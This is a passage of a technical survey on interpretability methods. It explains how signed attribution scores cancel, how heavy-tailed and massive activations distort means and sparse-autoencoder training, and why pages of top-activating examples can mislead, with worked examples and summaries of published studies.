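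The same approach works on the squared unit. With w = (0.6, 0.8), splitting the inputs by the sign of x₁ gives a mean gradient of about 0.96w in one half and −0.96w in the other. But a search that makes one split at a time can miss interactions between three features. Suppose the output is x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The slope for x₁ is then x₂x₃. After a split by x₂, slopes of −1 and 1 are still equally common in each half. The search stops because the split brought no improvement, even though a further split by x₃ would separate the slopes completely.

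If a simpler model predicts nearly as well, searching for regions may be unnecessary. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend trying additive models before more complex ones. An additive model without interaction terms gives each feature one curve that applies to every input.

### How much cancels across prompts?

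In language models, the opposing effects may come from different prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure this for activation patching. Let Iᵢ be the effect of patching a unit on prompt pair i. Then

cancellation ratio = 1 − |Σᵢ Iᵢ| / Σᵢ |Iᵢ|.

The ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. The units below all have a mean absolute effect of 2.

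| Effects on four prompt pairs | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4, −1, 2, −1 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 3, −3, 1, −1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio for models of several sizes, using 120 prompt pairs in which the model must work out who receives something. They found that opposite effects cancelled often enough that they averaged absolute values in their own method. They did not test how many important units a signed average would have missed.

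A unit can have a high ratio without having strong opposing effects. If a unit's scores were independent noise centred on zero, the size of their sum would grow with the square root of the number of prompt pairs n, while the sum of their absolute values would grow with n. The ratio would be roughly 1 − 1/√n, or 0.91 for 120 pairs. Kramár and colleagues partly guard against this by reporting the ratio separately for units with larger and smaller total absolute effects.

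### Summing over token positions

Cancellation can also happen within one prompt, because many methods add up a connection's scores at all token positions before comparing connections. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* identifies two errors this can cause. Positive and negative scores may cancel, and a connection with many small scores may rank above one with a single large score. Both errors occur in this invented example with five positions.

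| Connection | Scores by position | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, −9, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Q | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| R | 12, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Ranking by the signed sum puts P last because its two large scores cancel. Ranking by the sum of absolute values puts P first, but Q still ranks above R, even though R has the largest single score. R comes first only when the ranking uses the largest absolute value.

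In their position-aware study, Haklay and colleagues measured cancellation across positions by ranking GPT-2 small's connections in two ways on the task of identifying who receives something. For the first ranking, they added absolute scores over positions and prompts. For the second, they added signed scores over positions and then took the absolute value of each prompt's total, so any difference between the rankings came from cancellation across positions. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they applied a single method to different subsets of the data.

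The second error was about as large. Ranking by the sum of absolute scores instead of the largest absolute score changed 17.5% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.6% in the control. Both differences fell to about 12% for the top 10%, so the choice of method affected the highest-ranked connections most.

One solution is to score each connection separately at each position. On the task of predicting a year later than the one in the prompt, this method matched the full model's behaviour about as well as the older method did, but used far fewer connections. Some of this reduction occurs because circuits without positions must include a connection at every position, even if it matters at only one.

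Keeping positions separate is easy when every prompt has the same structure. When structures differ, Haklay and colleagues label spans of text by their role, so that "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. They then add the signed scores within each span and average over prompts. Scores from different spans can no longer cancel, but scores from the same span still can, both within a prompt and across prompts.

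*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found less cancellation in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Summing signed scores over positions cancelled 7–13% of the total absolute attribution.

This is consistent with the 17.1% for GPT-2, which is the share of top-ranked connections that changed, not the share of attribution that cancelled. The copying task also limited how much attribution could cancel, because the normal and altered prompts differed at only five positions that could receive any attribution, and 64–74% of it fell on the position where the model made its prediction. Even when little attribution cancels in total, the scores of a few connections like P can cancel almost completely.

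*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still sums each component's signed scores over positions, and for attention heads it also sums over the numbers that make up the head's output.

### Opposing pathways inside one score

Even a score for one unit on one input may be a sum of opposing effects. Suppose a unit raises the output by 5 through one later unit and lowers it by 5 through another. Its total effect on that input is 0, so averaging the absolute values of such scores over many inputs cannot recover the two separate effects. Ablating the unit with both later units intact would correctly show that the output does not depend on it for that input. But ablating one of the later units would leave the first unit with a large effect on the output.

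When opposite effects nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient estimate of one effect becomes a large relative error in the total. Suppose a unit has a direct effect of 10 on the output and an indirect effect of −9.5 through later layers, for a total of 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, it becomes −9.975, and the estimated total is 0.025, a twentieth of the true value.

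Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. Blocking a layer removes some of the indirect effects, so the remaining effects no longer cancel. They then average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires one backward pass per layer. For the three most serious misses that this corrected in one test, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect for one unit and 12.2 times for another, which fits their explanation. The third unit had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

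Liu and colleagues instead score whole paths, each running from an input value through one unit in each layer to the output. To score a path, they multiply the rates of change along it and accumulate the product as the input moves gradually from a baseline to its actual value. The scores of all paths through a unit add up to the unit's score.

Liu and colleagues applied this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One unit in the first hidden layer was active on pictures of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for "3". The unit could affect that score along 16,384 routes through the next two layers. The positive and negative contributions along these routes were each about as large as when the unit had a strong net effect, but here they almost cancelled. Liu and colleagues chose this unit because it was often active and generally important, and because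 its contribution barely tracked its activation, so the example shows that such cancellation happens but not how common it is.

In Liu and colleagues' model of a mouse retina, each output cell receives signals along 256 paths, one for each pair of channels in the two hidden layers. Individual channels carried both excitation and inhibition, which partly cancelled. The strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones and became active just as excitation peaked. Liu and colleagues suggest that inhibition sharpens the cell's response, which a net score for each channel could not have shown.

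Path scores can cancel out when researchers average them over inputs. In an image model built from attention heads, Liu and colleagues found that the interactions between heads varied and changed sign from one picture to another.

### What absolute values cost

Taking absolute values keeps scores from canceling but discards their signs. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would preserve that information. Adding the two totals gives the signed sum, and adding their absolute values gives the sum of absolute scores.

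Absolute values also keep effects that researchers want to remove, such as GPT-2's bias towards "John", which Nanda cancelled by averaging over pairs of prompts. A unit that carried only this bias might score +1 when John is the right answer and −1 when Mary is. Its signed mean of 0 correctly indicates that it does not help with the task, while its mean absolute value of 1 makes it look important. But the absolute value would be more useful to someone studying the bias.

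Taking absolute values also stops random errors from canceling. Suppose a unit has no effect, but its estimated scores contain normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Over enough inputs, its signed mean approaches 0, but its mean absolute value approaches about 0.4. That is twice the value for unit B, which scored 0.2 on every input.

The error grows when a method adds up many absolute scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes scoring a unit by summing the absolute scores of all its connections. If a unit had 1,000 connections with no real effect, and each score had an error with a standard deviation of 0.01, its total would be about 8. A unit with a single accurately measured connection of strength 5 would rank below it. Researchers could estimate how much of a total comes from error by patching between prompts that do not differ in the behaviour under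 study, and then check which units score clearly above that level.

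## What do rare, very large values do to a summary?

Taking absolute values stops scores from cancelling, but a single very large score can still outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 9,999 tokens and 10,000 on one other token. Its median activation is 1, but its mean is about 2. About half of that mean comes from the one token, and no token has an activation close to 2.

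The mean varies more from sample to sample when the samples are smaller. If such a token appears once in every 10,000, about 90% of samples of 1,000 tokens contain none and have a mean of 1. Most of the others contain exactly one and have a mean of about 11. A researcher with a single sample would see either a weak, steady unit or a strong one.

### Heavy tails and slow averages

A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare, very large values carry much of the total. The standard mathematical example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a value exceeds x is

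(m/x)ᵃ,

where m is the smallest possible value and a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. If a is above 1, the mean is finite, and the top fraction p of values holds a share of the total equal to

p^(1 − 1/a).

The top fraction p consists of the values above t = m × p^(−1/a). Their share of the total is the integral of each value times its density from t upwards, divided by the same integral from m upwards. This ratio is (t/m)^(1 − a), which equals the share given earlier.

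| Tail index a | Share of the total held by the top 1% | Share of values below the mean | Data needed to halve the error of a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 70% | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 22% | 81% | 8 times as much |
| 1.1 | 66% | 93% | 2,048 times as much |

The last column follows from how quickly the error of a mean over n values shrinks as n grows. The error is usually proportional to 1/√n, but this requires a finite variance, which a Pareto distribution has only if its index a is above 2. If a is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/a).

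This happens because much of the total comes from values that a sample may not contain. With a = 1.1, the top 1 in 10,000 values make up 43% of the total. A sample of 10,000 contains one of these values on average, but 37% of samples contain none, and the means of those samples average 57% of the true mean. Occasionally a sample includes an extreme value, which makes its mean far too high.

Activations in a real network have a largest value, so their means eventually settle. For the unit with one activation of 10,000, the usual normal approximation gives about 960,000 tokens as the sample needed to estimate the mean to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. The formula that Binder and colleagues used, which depends only on the range of the scores, gives 4.6 billion.

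Kurtosis is a common measure of how heavy the tails are. With μ as the mean and E for an average, it is

E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])².

The unit above has a kurtosis of 9,998, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. High kurtosis is a sign of outliers, but it does not measure how far they have moved the mean. If the one large activation were 100 instead of 10,000, the kurtosis would still be 9,998, because the distribution would have the same shape, but the mean would be only 1.01.

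### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Values this extreme occur in ordinary language models. Between layers, a transformer holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and each place in the list is a dimension. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call one of these numbers a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. In this model, massive activations occur in only two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

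If a dimension is very large on a few tokens and small on the rest, its mean depends on how long the pieces of text are. Across 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Suppose a dimension has this value on the first token of every piece and averages 0.2 on the rest. Its mean is about 0.8 if researchers cut their texts into pieces of 4,096 tokens, and about 20 if they use pieces of 128.

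*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one or two early blocks. These blocks in effect measure how well a token matches one direction, square the result like the squared unit in the previous section, and multiply it by a very large number. The value then passes through the middle layers almost unchanged until blocks near the end cancel it.

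Activations can also be heavy-tailed across units rather than across inputs. Suppose unit U has activations of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 996 on five tokens, and unit V has 200 on all five. Only U is heavy-tailed across inputs, because V doesn't vary. But if the other units in V's layer have activations near 1, V dominates every sum, distance or percentage computed over the layer. Taking medians over tokens won't help, because V's median is also 200.

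*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for dimensions like V in the last layers of eight models. The researchers counted a dimension as an outlier if its median over 50,000 texts was among the top 1% of all magnitudes in the layer, and found between 4 and 38 per model. Setting these to zero reduced the accuracy of next-word predictions from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, but barely changed it in OPT-13B or Gemma-9B. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When they kept only the outlier dimensions, most models predicted a few very common tokens such as "the".

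The dimensions that are large on many tokens are mostly different from the ones with massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

Kurtosis can describe either kind of tail, depending on what researchers average over. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) computes it over the dimensions of a single token. In small versions of GPT-2, it was 140 after training with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and about 3 after training with plain gradient descent, which learned more slowly. A new training algorithm and a change to the attention formula together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. At least some of the tail therefore comes from how developers train a model rather than from what it has to learn.

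A heavy tail in the full data may also be absent from the subset that a researcher summarises. In Llama-3.1, one dimension holds 32% of the variance, but *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) studied the model's refusals and judgements at one token where this outlier does not appear. Gradient-based attributions may have a heavy tail of their own. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reports that gradients concentrate on the few tokens that attract most of the attention, which are often the tokens with massive activations.

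### Outlier tokens can turn a mean in another direction

When researchers average the activations of many units across tokens, outliers can change the direction of the mean as well as its size. Suppose nine tokens have activations (1, 0) on two units and a tenth has (0, 100). Their mean is (0.9, 10), which is about ten times as long as the activations of a typical token and almost at right angles to them. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the tokens' activations, which here is (1, 0). If fewer than half of the tokens are outliers, there is a limit to how far they can move the geometric median, however extreme they are.

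Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the mean with the geometric median in 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The two agreed closely in 15 models. In the other four, two image models and two text models, a few outlier tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as large as the geometric median. In three of these four, the mean also pointed 44° to 73° away from the geometric median.

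This matters because researchers often subtract the mean from a network's activations before a sparse autoencoder processes them. Simon and colleagues set up autoencoders with 8,192 latents, of which only the 64 strongest could fire on any token. Before any training, they counted how many never fired on 100,000 tokens. For each model, the table gives the layer where the choice between the mean and the geometric median made the most difference.

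| Model | Nothing subtracted | Mean subtracted | Geometric median subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (text) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (text) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, subtracting the mean was worse than subtracting nothing. If the mean lies far from the typical token, subtracting it shifts nearly all tokens by the same large amount. That shift determines which latents are strongest, so the same latents fire on almost every token and the rest never fire.

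The ordinary mean works well when the outliers are dimensions rather than tokens. In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, some dimensions are large on every token. Subtracting the mean removed this constant offset and reduced the share of latents that never fired from 98% to under 5%.

### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Massive activations also distort the scores that researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models, where a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If that direction holds a share w, then

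total unexplained variance = w × (share unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (share unexplained elsewhere).

The autoencoders reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance outside that direction, 1 − w, is about 0.0011. The autoencoder failed to explain 33% of this remaining variance, but that lowered its score by only 0.04 percentage points, to 99.96%.

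Delisle and Tan also ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted text when they set each one to zero. They then trained new autoencoders from different random starting points and looked for matching latents. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Descriptions of the top 50 would therefore mostly cover latents particular to one training run.

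The likely cause is that many different sets of latents can add up to the dominant direction, and each training run produces its own set. Each latent in the set also points partly in other directions, and these parts cancel within the set. Removing one latent stops them from cancelling fully, which harms the model's predictions and makes the latent look important. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction, and this caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole latent.

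Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards solved most of the problem. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Ignoring the first token of each text is simpler but less reliable. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%.

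### A negative mean and a positive median

Measured effects can be heavy-tailed even if the activations are not, especially when the score is a ratio. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, looked for directions in activation space that represent changes of meaning. They took pairs of texts with different meanings, removed up to 32 of these directions from the second text's activations, and checked whether the model's predictions moved towards those for the first text. Their score is

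R = 1 − (distance from the target after the change) / (distance before it),

where the distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A score of 1 means that the predictions match the target exactly, 0 means no progress, and a negative score means that they moved away.

With all 32 directions, the median scores for seven models ranged from 0.074 to 0.290. For one of them, Falcon3, the median was 0.169 but the mean was negative. Two control interventions on Falcon3 had medians close to zero (−0.007 and −0.003).

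Ahtesham and Zhong attribute the disagreement to pairs whose predictions were already similar, because dividing by a tiny starting distance produces a huge ratio. Suppose 449 pairs each score 0.169, and in one more pair the distance rises from 0.005 to 0.5, which gives a score of −99. The mean of all 450 scores is then −0.05. Ahtesham and Zhong had already excluded the pairs with the smallest and largest 5% of starting distances, but this did not remove the tail.

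The median is a sensible choice here, but it would hide real harm to a minority of pairs. Another option is to add up the distances before dividing. If the 449 ordinary pairs each start at a distance of 1, this gives a score of 0.168. The unusual pair still counts, but only in proportion to how far its predictions moved.

### When do robust estimators help?

A robust estimator is a statistic that a few extreme values cannot change much. The median and the geometric median are examples. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Median-of-means splits the data into random blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages.

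The table applies these to the unit with an activation of 10,000 on one token in every 10,000, and 1 on the rest.

| Statistic | 10,000 tokens, one outlier | 1,000,000 tokens, 100 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Median-of-means, ten blocks | 1 | about 2 |

With 10,000 tokens, only one of the ten blocks contains the outlier, so it has almost no effect on median-of-means. With a million, each block contains about ten outliers and has a mean of about 2. Median-of-means therefore approaches the true mean as the number of tokens grows, while the median and the trimmed mean stay close to the typical token's value. The right choice depends on whether the researcher wants to know the true mean or the typical value.

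In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) tested whether median-of-means helps in practice. They fit a linear approximation to how a model's activations change from layer to layer, and asked how much data they needed to identify its eigenvalues, the numbers that describe its behaviour independently of the choice of coordinates. With ordinary averages, their proof that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n requires tails about as light as those of a normal distribution. With median-of-means, the proof only requires the average fourth power of the values to be finite. For 95% confidence, the theorem splits the data into 24 blocks.

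On real models, the two methods mostly gave results within 2% of each other. Dhor and Chen transform the activations before fitting the approximation, and this transformation had already removed most of the tail. Afterward, kurtosis was typically only 0.19 above that of a normal distribution.

The exception was a layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, where kurtosis was 50.7 above that of a normal distribution. According to the fitted rates, halving the error there takes about 7 times as much data with median-of-means and 11 times as much with ordinary averages. Dhor and Chen report that the two methods differed as predicted on artificial heavy-tailed data, but their error rates for that test favour ordinary averages.

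Robust estimators can be less accurate than a mean when there are no outliers. For normally distributed data, a median needs about 57% more values than a mean to be equally precise. Median-of-means can also be slightly worse than an ordinary mean on light-tailed data.

### The rare values may be the mechanism

Trimming the largest values can discard what researchers are looking for. This is often the case with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which are designed to be zero on most tokens. If a latent fires on 0.5% of tokens, its median is 0, and so is its mean after removing the top 1% of values. Trimming has then removed every token on which the latent fires, including those that top-k examples would show.

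Massive activations can be essential too. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set just four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. But replacing the four with their average values did no harm, which suggests that they act as constants and that the model depends on their large size but not on their small variations from text to text.

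Other models depend less on massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test of setting these activations to zero and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose from 7.3 to about 18,400 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.1 to 6.2 in Phi-4. They found no clear way to predict which models would get much worse, so an activation's size alone does not establish its importance.

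A summary of the typical unit can miss the most important ones, because they can be a tiny minority. In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) scored 1.35 million internal dimensions of Qwen1.5-MoE by their average squared gradients on 128 school mathematics problems. The top 12 scored about 1,000 times the average. Setting these 12 to zero reduced accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test from 35.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%.

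The 12 dimensions had unusually large activations, and zeroing them cut attention to the first token by about 70% in the middle layers. He and colleagues suggest that this disrupts any task in which the model has to write a long answer, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one token. Accuracy on coding tasks also fell, from 28.6% to 10.7%. The dimensions therefore may not do mathematics, and zeroing them may have removed a constant that the model needs for writing at length. Replacing the 12 activations with their averages would test this. If accuracy on GSM8K recovered, the dimensions would be supplying a constant rather than calculating anything about the problem.

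## What do a unit's strongest examples leave out?

A page of top-k examples shows only a unit's largest activations, which are the ones trimming would remove. Leaving out the rest can hide most of what the unit responds to.

Suppose a unit fires for two unrelated concepts that never occur on the same token. In a sample of a million tokens, concept A occurs on 1% of tokens and activates the unit with a mean of 3. Concept B occurs on 10% of tokens, with a mean of 1. Both sets of activations follow an exponential distribution, so the expected number of tokens with an activation above t is

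10,000 × e^(−t/3) for A and

100,000 × e^(−t) for B.

B's activations add up to about 100,000 and A's to about 30,000, so B accounts for 77% of the unit's total activation. But above t = 18.6 there are about 20 A tokens and an expected 0.0008 B tokens. The top 20 tokens are therefore almost surely all A, and someone who saw only those would have no reason to suspect that B exists. Those 20 tokens make up about 0.3% of the total activation.

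B is missing from the strongest examples because its activations become rare much faster as t rises, which soon outweighs its tenfold lead in frequency. Exponential tails are fairly light, so B can be left out even without outliers as extreme as massive activations.

A longer list eventually includes B, but not at a length that anyone would read.

| k | Expected A tokens | Expected B tokens |
|---|---|---|
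| 20 | 20 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 922 | 78 |
| 10,000 | 3,930 | 6,070 |
| 110,000 (every token that activates the unit) | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, about 15 of the top 20 would be B. In 10,000 tokens, about 4 would be, and in 100,000 the expected number is 0.08. Twenty examples are a smaller fraction of a larger sample, so they come from further out in the tail. Two researchers could examine the same unit on the same kind of text and disagree about what it detects because one of them used more text. If the number of top examples grows in proportion to the sample, the mixture stays the same. For example, the top 0.1% of tokens are about 8% B at any sample size.

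### One neuron, three meanings

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, an early language model, and recorded the 768 activations in its final layer at a special token that precedes each sentence. For each neuron they studied, they listed the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

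On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most strongly described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each set of sentences had a clear pattern, but seeing one pattern would not lead a reader to expect the other two.

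| Source | Sentences | Patterns that annotators found in top sentences, for various neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | Nested quotation marks, programming, relationship advice |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Military conflict, population statistics, etymology |
| A random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | Sport, school districts, legal language |
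| Novels | 198,085 | Quoted speech, sentence fragments, flirtation |

To check how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, and others were the top ten for a random direction, which is a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 neurons and is not expected to stand for a concept. The rest were ten random sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they had been selected by activation.

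Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 random sets (14%). When they compared the sources, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

In this experiment, the top sentences for random directions formed patterns about as often as those for real neurons, so a clear theme on a page of examples is poor evidence that the unit is meaningful. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the study reported no confidence intervals. Standard 95% intervals, calculated from the counts, are 59–93% for neurons, 65–93% for random directions and 4–32% for random sentences. The sample was large enough to distinguish top sentences from random ones, but it could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions.

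### Where the illusion comes from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The first is that the four collections of text occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore in a different region for each collection, and needn't have anything in common.

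Merging the sources would not have solved this. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of sources, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one source had higher activations than any from the other, so a merged top ten would have come entirely from one source, just as concept A fills the whole page in the two-concept example.

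Second, BERT places sentences about similar topics close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often near neighbours, so they tend to share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distribution of similarities among a direction's top sentences with the distribution of similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The distributions overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010), on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are small, so top sentences were usually much less alike than nearest neighbours.

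The third source is the annotators. One reported 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6, so some of the patterns may depend on the annotator.

The paper also distinguishes three ways BERT could represent a concept. A global concept becomes steadily more common as one moves along a direction, whatever the text. A dataset-level concept does so only within one collection of text. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences that doesn't become more common along any direction.

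Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the first two by sorting each source's sentences into five equal groups, from a neuron's lowest activations to its highest, and checking whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. In any one source, it did so for 23–30% of the combinations of neuron and token, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of combinations showed a trend in all four sources, so most trends were specific to some of the sources. But if the results were independent, a trend would appear in all four by chance less than once in ten million cases, so BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning. They are hard to recognise from the top ten sentences because those sentences may share one of their many other properties instead.

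The top-ten lists for different neurons also shared many sentences. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in these lists. A question about a line in a Dr. Dre song appeared in 56 lists. These outliers didn't cause the illusion, though, because it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

These findings come from one small model from 2018, mostly from its final layer, with a single activation per sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at earlier layers. The result has still been influential. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists explanations that change with the dataset among the reasons researchers turned from neurons to learned features such as SAE latents.

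### Do top examples of SAE latents depend on the dataset too?

The problem remains with latents. Neuronpedia, a public website that shows examples for millions of latents, used 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each for one autoencoder in Qwen3-32B. That is about 2.1 million tokens, all from one dataset. A concept that appears once in every ten million tokens would be absent from about 81% of samples of this size.

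Several recent experiments generated new text instead of searching only a fixed corpus. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested a generator that takes a latent's direction and writes texts meant to activate it. For 31% of 512 latents, the best of eight generated texts activated the latent more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The corpus's strongest example was therefore below the highest activation these latents can reach. The generator also failed in 11% of cases, where none of its eight texts activated the latent at all.

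The missing examples can lead to a wrong description. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's description of one latent concerned web development instructions, but texts written to fit it did not activate the latent at all. Texts written to fit a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated it very strongly. For this latent and one other, the new texts exceeded the highest activation Neuronpedia had recorded. The two latents were chosen to illustrate the method, so they do not show how often this happens.

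In an extreme case, a page has no examples at all. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes a latent that researchers had considered dead because it never fired on their data. The words its output weights promoted suggested video games and their players. The researchers used that hint to write a text that activated the latent.

Output weights can also reveal something that top examples leave out. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's prediction on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the text that activates the neuron doesn't include the name.

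If an interpretation depends on the text it was drawn from, researchers need to decide which text is relevant. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers want to anticipate how a model will behave in situations nobody has seen yet, and that a corpus of familiar text is least informative about those situations.

### The best input can be an untypical one

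For image models, researchers often adjust an image's pixels until it activates a unit as strongly as possible, instead of searching a dataset for strong examples. The resulting image doesn't depend on which pictures were available to search, but it may look nothing like the inputs that normally activate the unit.

Leavitt and Morcos retell an example by Ferenc Huszár, who imagined a neuron that responds to random noise, the static on an old television. Such a neuron's ideal input can be a plain grey square. To see why, let xⱼ be the difference between pixel value j and medium grey, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Suppose the unit's activation is higher the more probable an image is as a sample of noise. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that probability density is

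−½ (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²),

where d is the number of pixel values. It is highest when every xⱼ is zero, which is the grey square.

Yet noise almost never looks grey. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values. For noise, the sum of their squares has a mean of 150,528 and a standard deviation of only about 549, so it will never be near zero in practice. This makes it essentially impossible for all the values to be near grey at once, even though each one is most likely to be near grey. In *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, Huszár draws the general lesson that the most probable point of a high-dimensional distribution may not resemble typical samples from it.

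Real examples would do better here if the dataset contained images with low enough contrast. Among a million noise images, the one with the highest activation would have about 99% of the usual contrast and would still look like static. But a dataset of photographs might include some with less contrast than the noise, such as pictures of fog, and these would outrank every noise image and fill the page of strongest examples.

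### How much do weaker activations matter?

The two-concept unit was constructed to have most of its activation outside its top examples. Two studies of image classifiers measured how much real networks depend on the activations that top examples leave out.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, ablated each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting it to zero. For every image in a test set of 50,000, they recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. They expressed each change as a share of the network's total accuracy or total loss. The impact on an image is the average of the two shares, with signs chosen so that a positive number means that the channel helps. Their measure, Top Impact, is

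TI(β) = (sum of |impact| over the fraction β of images with the highest activation) / (sum of |impact| over all images).

If all images mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table shows the average over all channels, and the last column is the share of the impact divided by the share of the images.

| Images with the highest activation | Share of images | Share of total impact | Impact per image, relative to the average |
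|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% | 3.1 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% | 1.5 |

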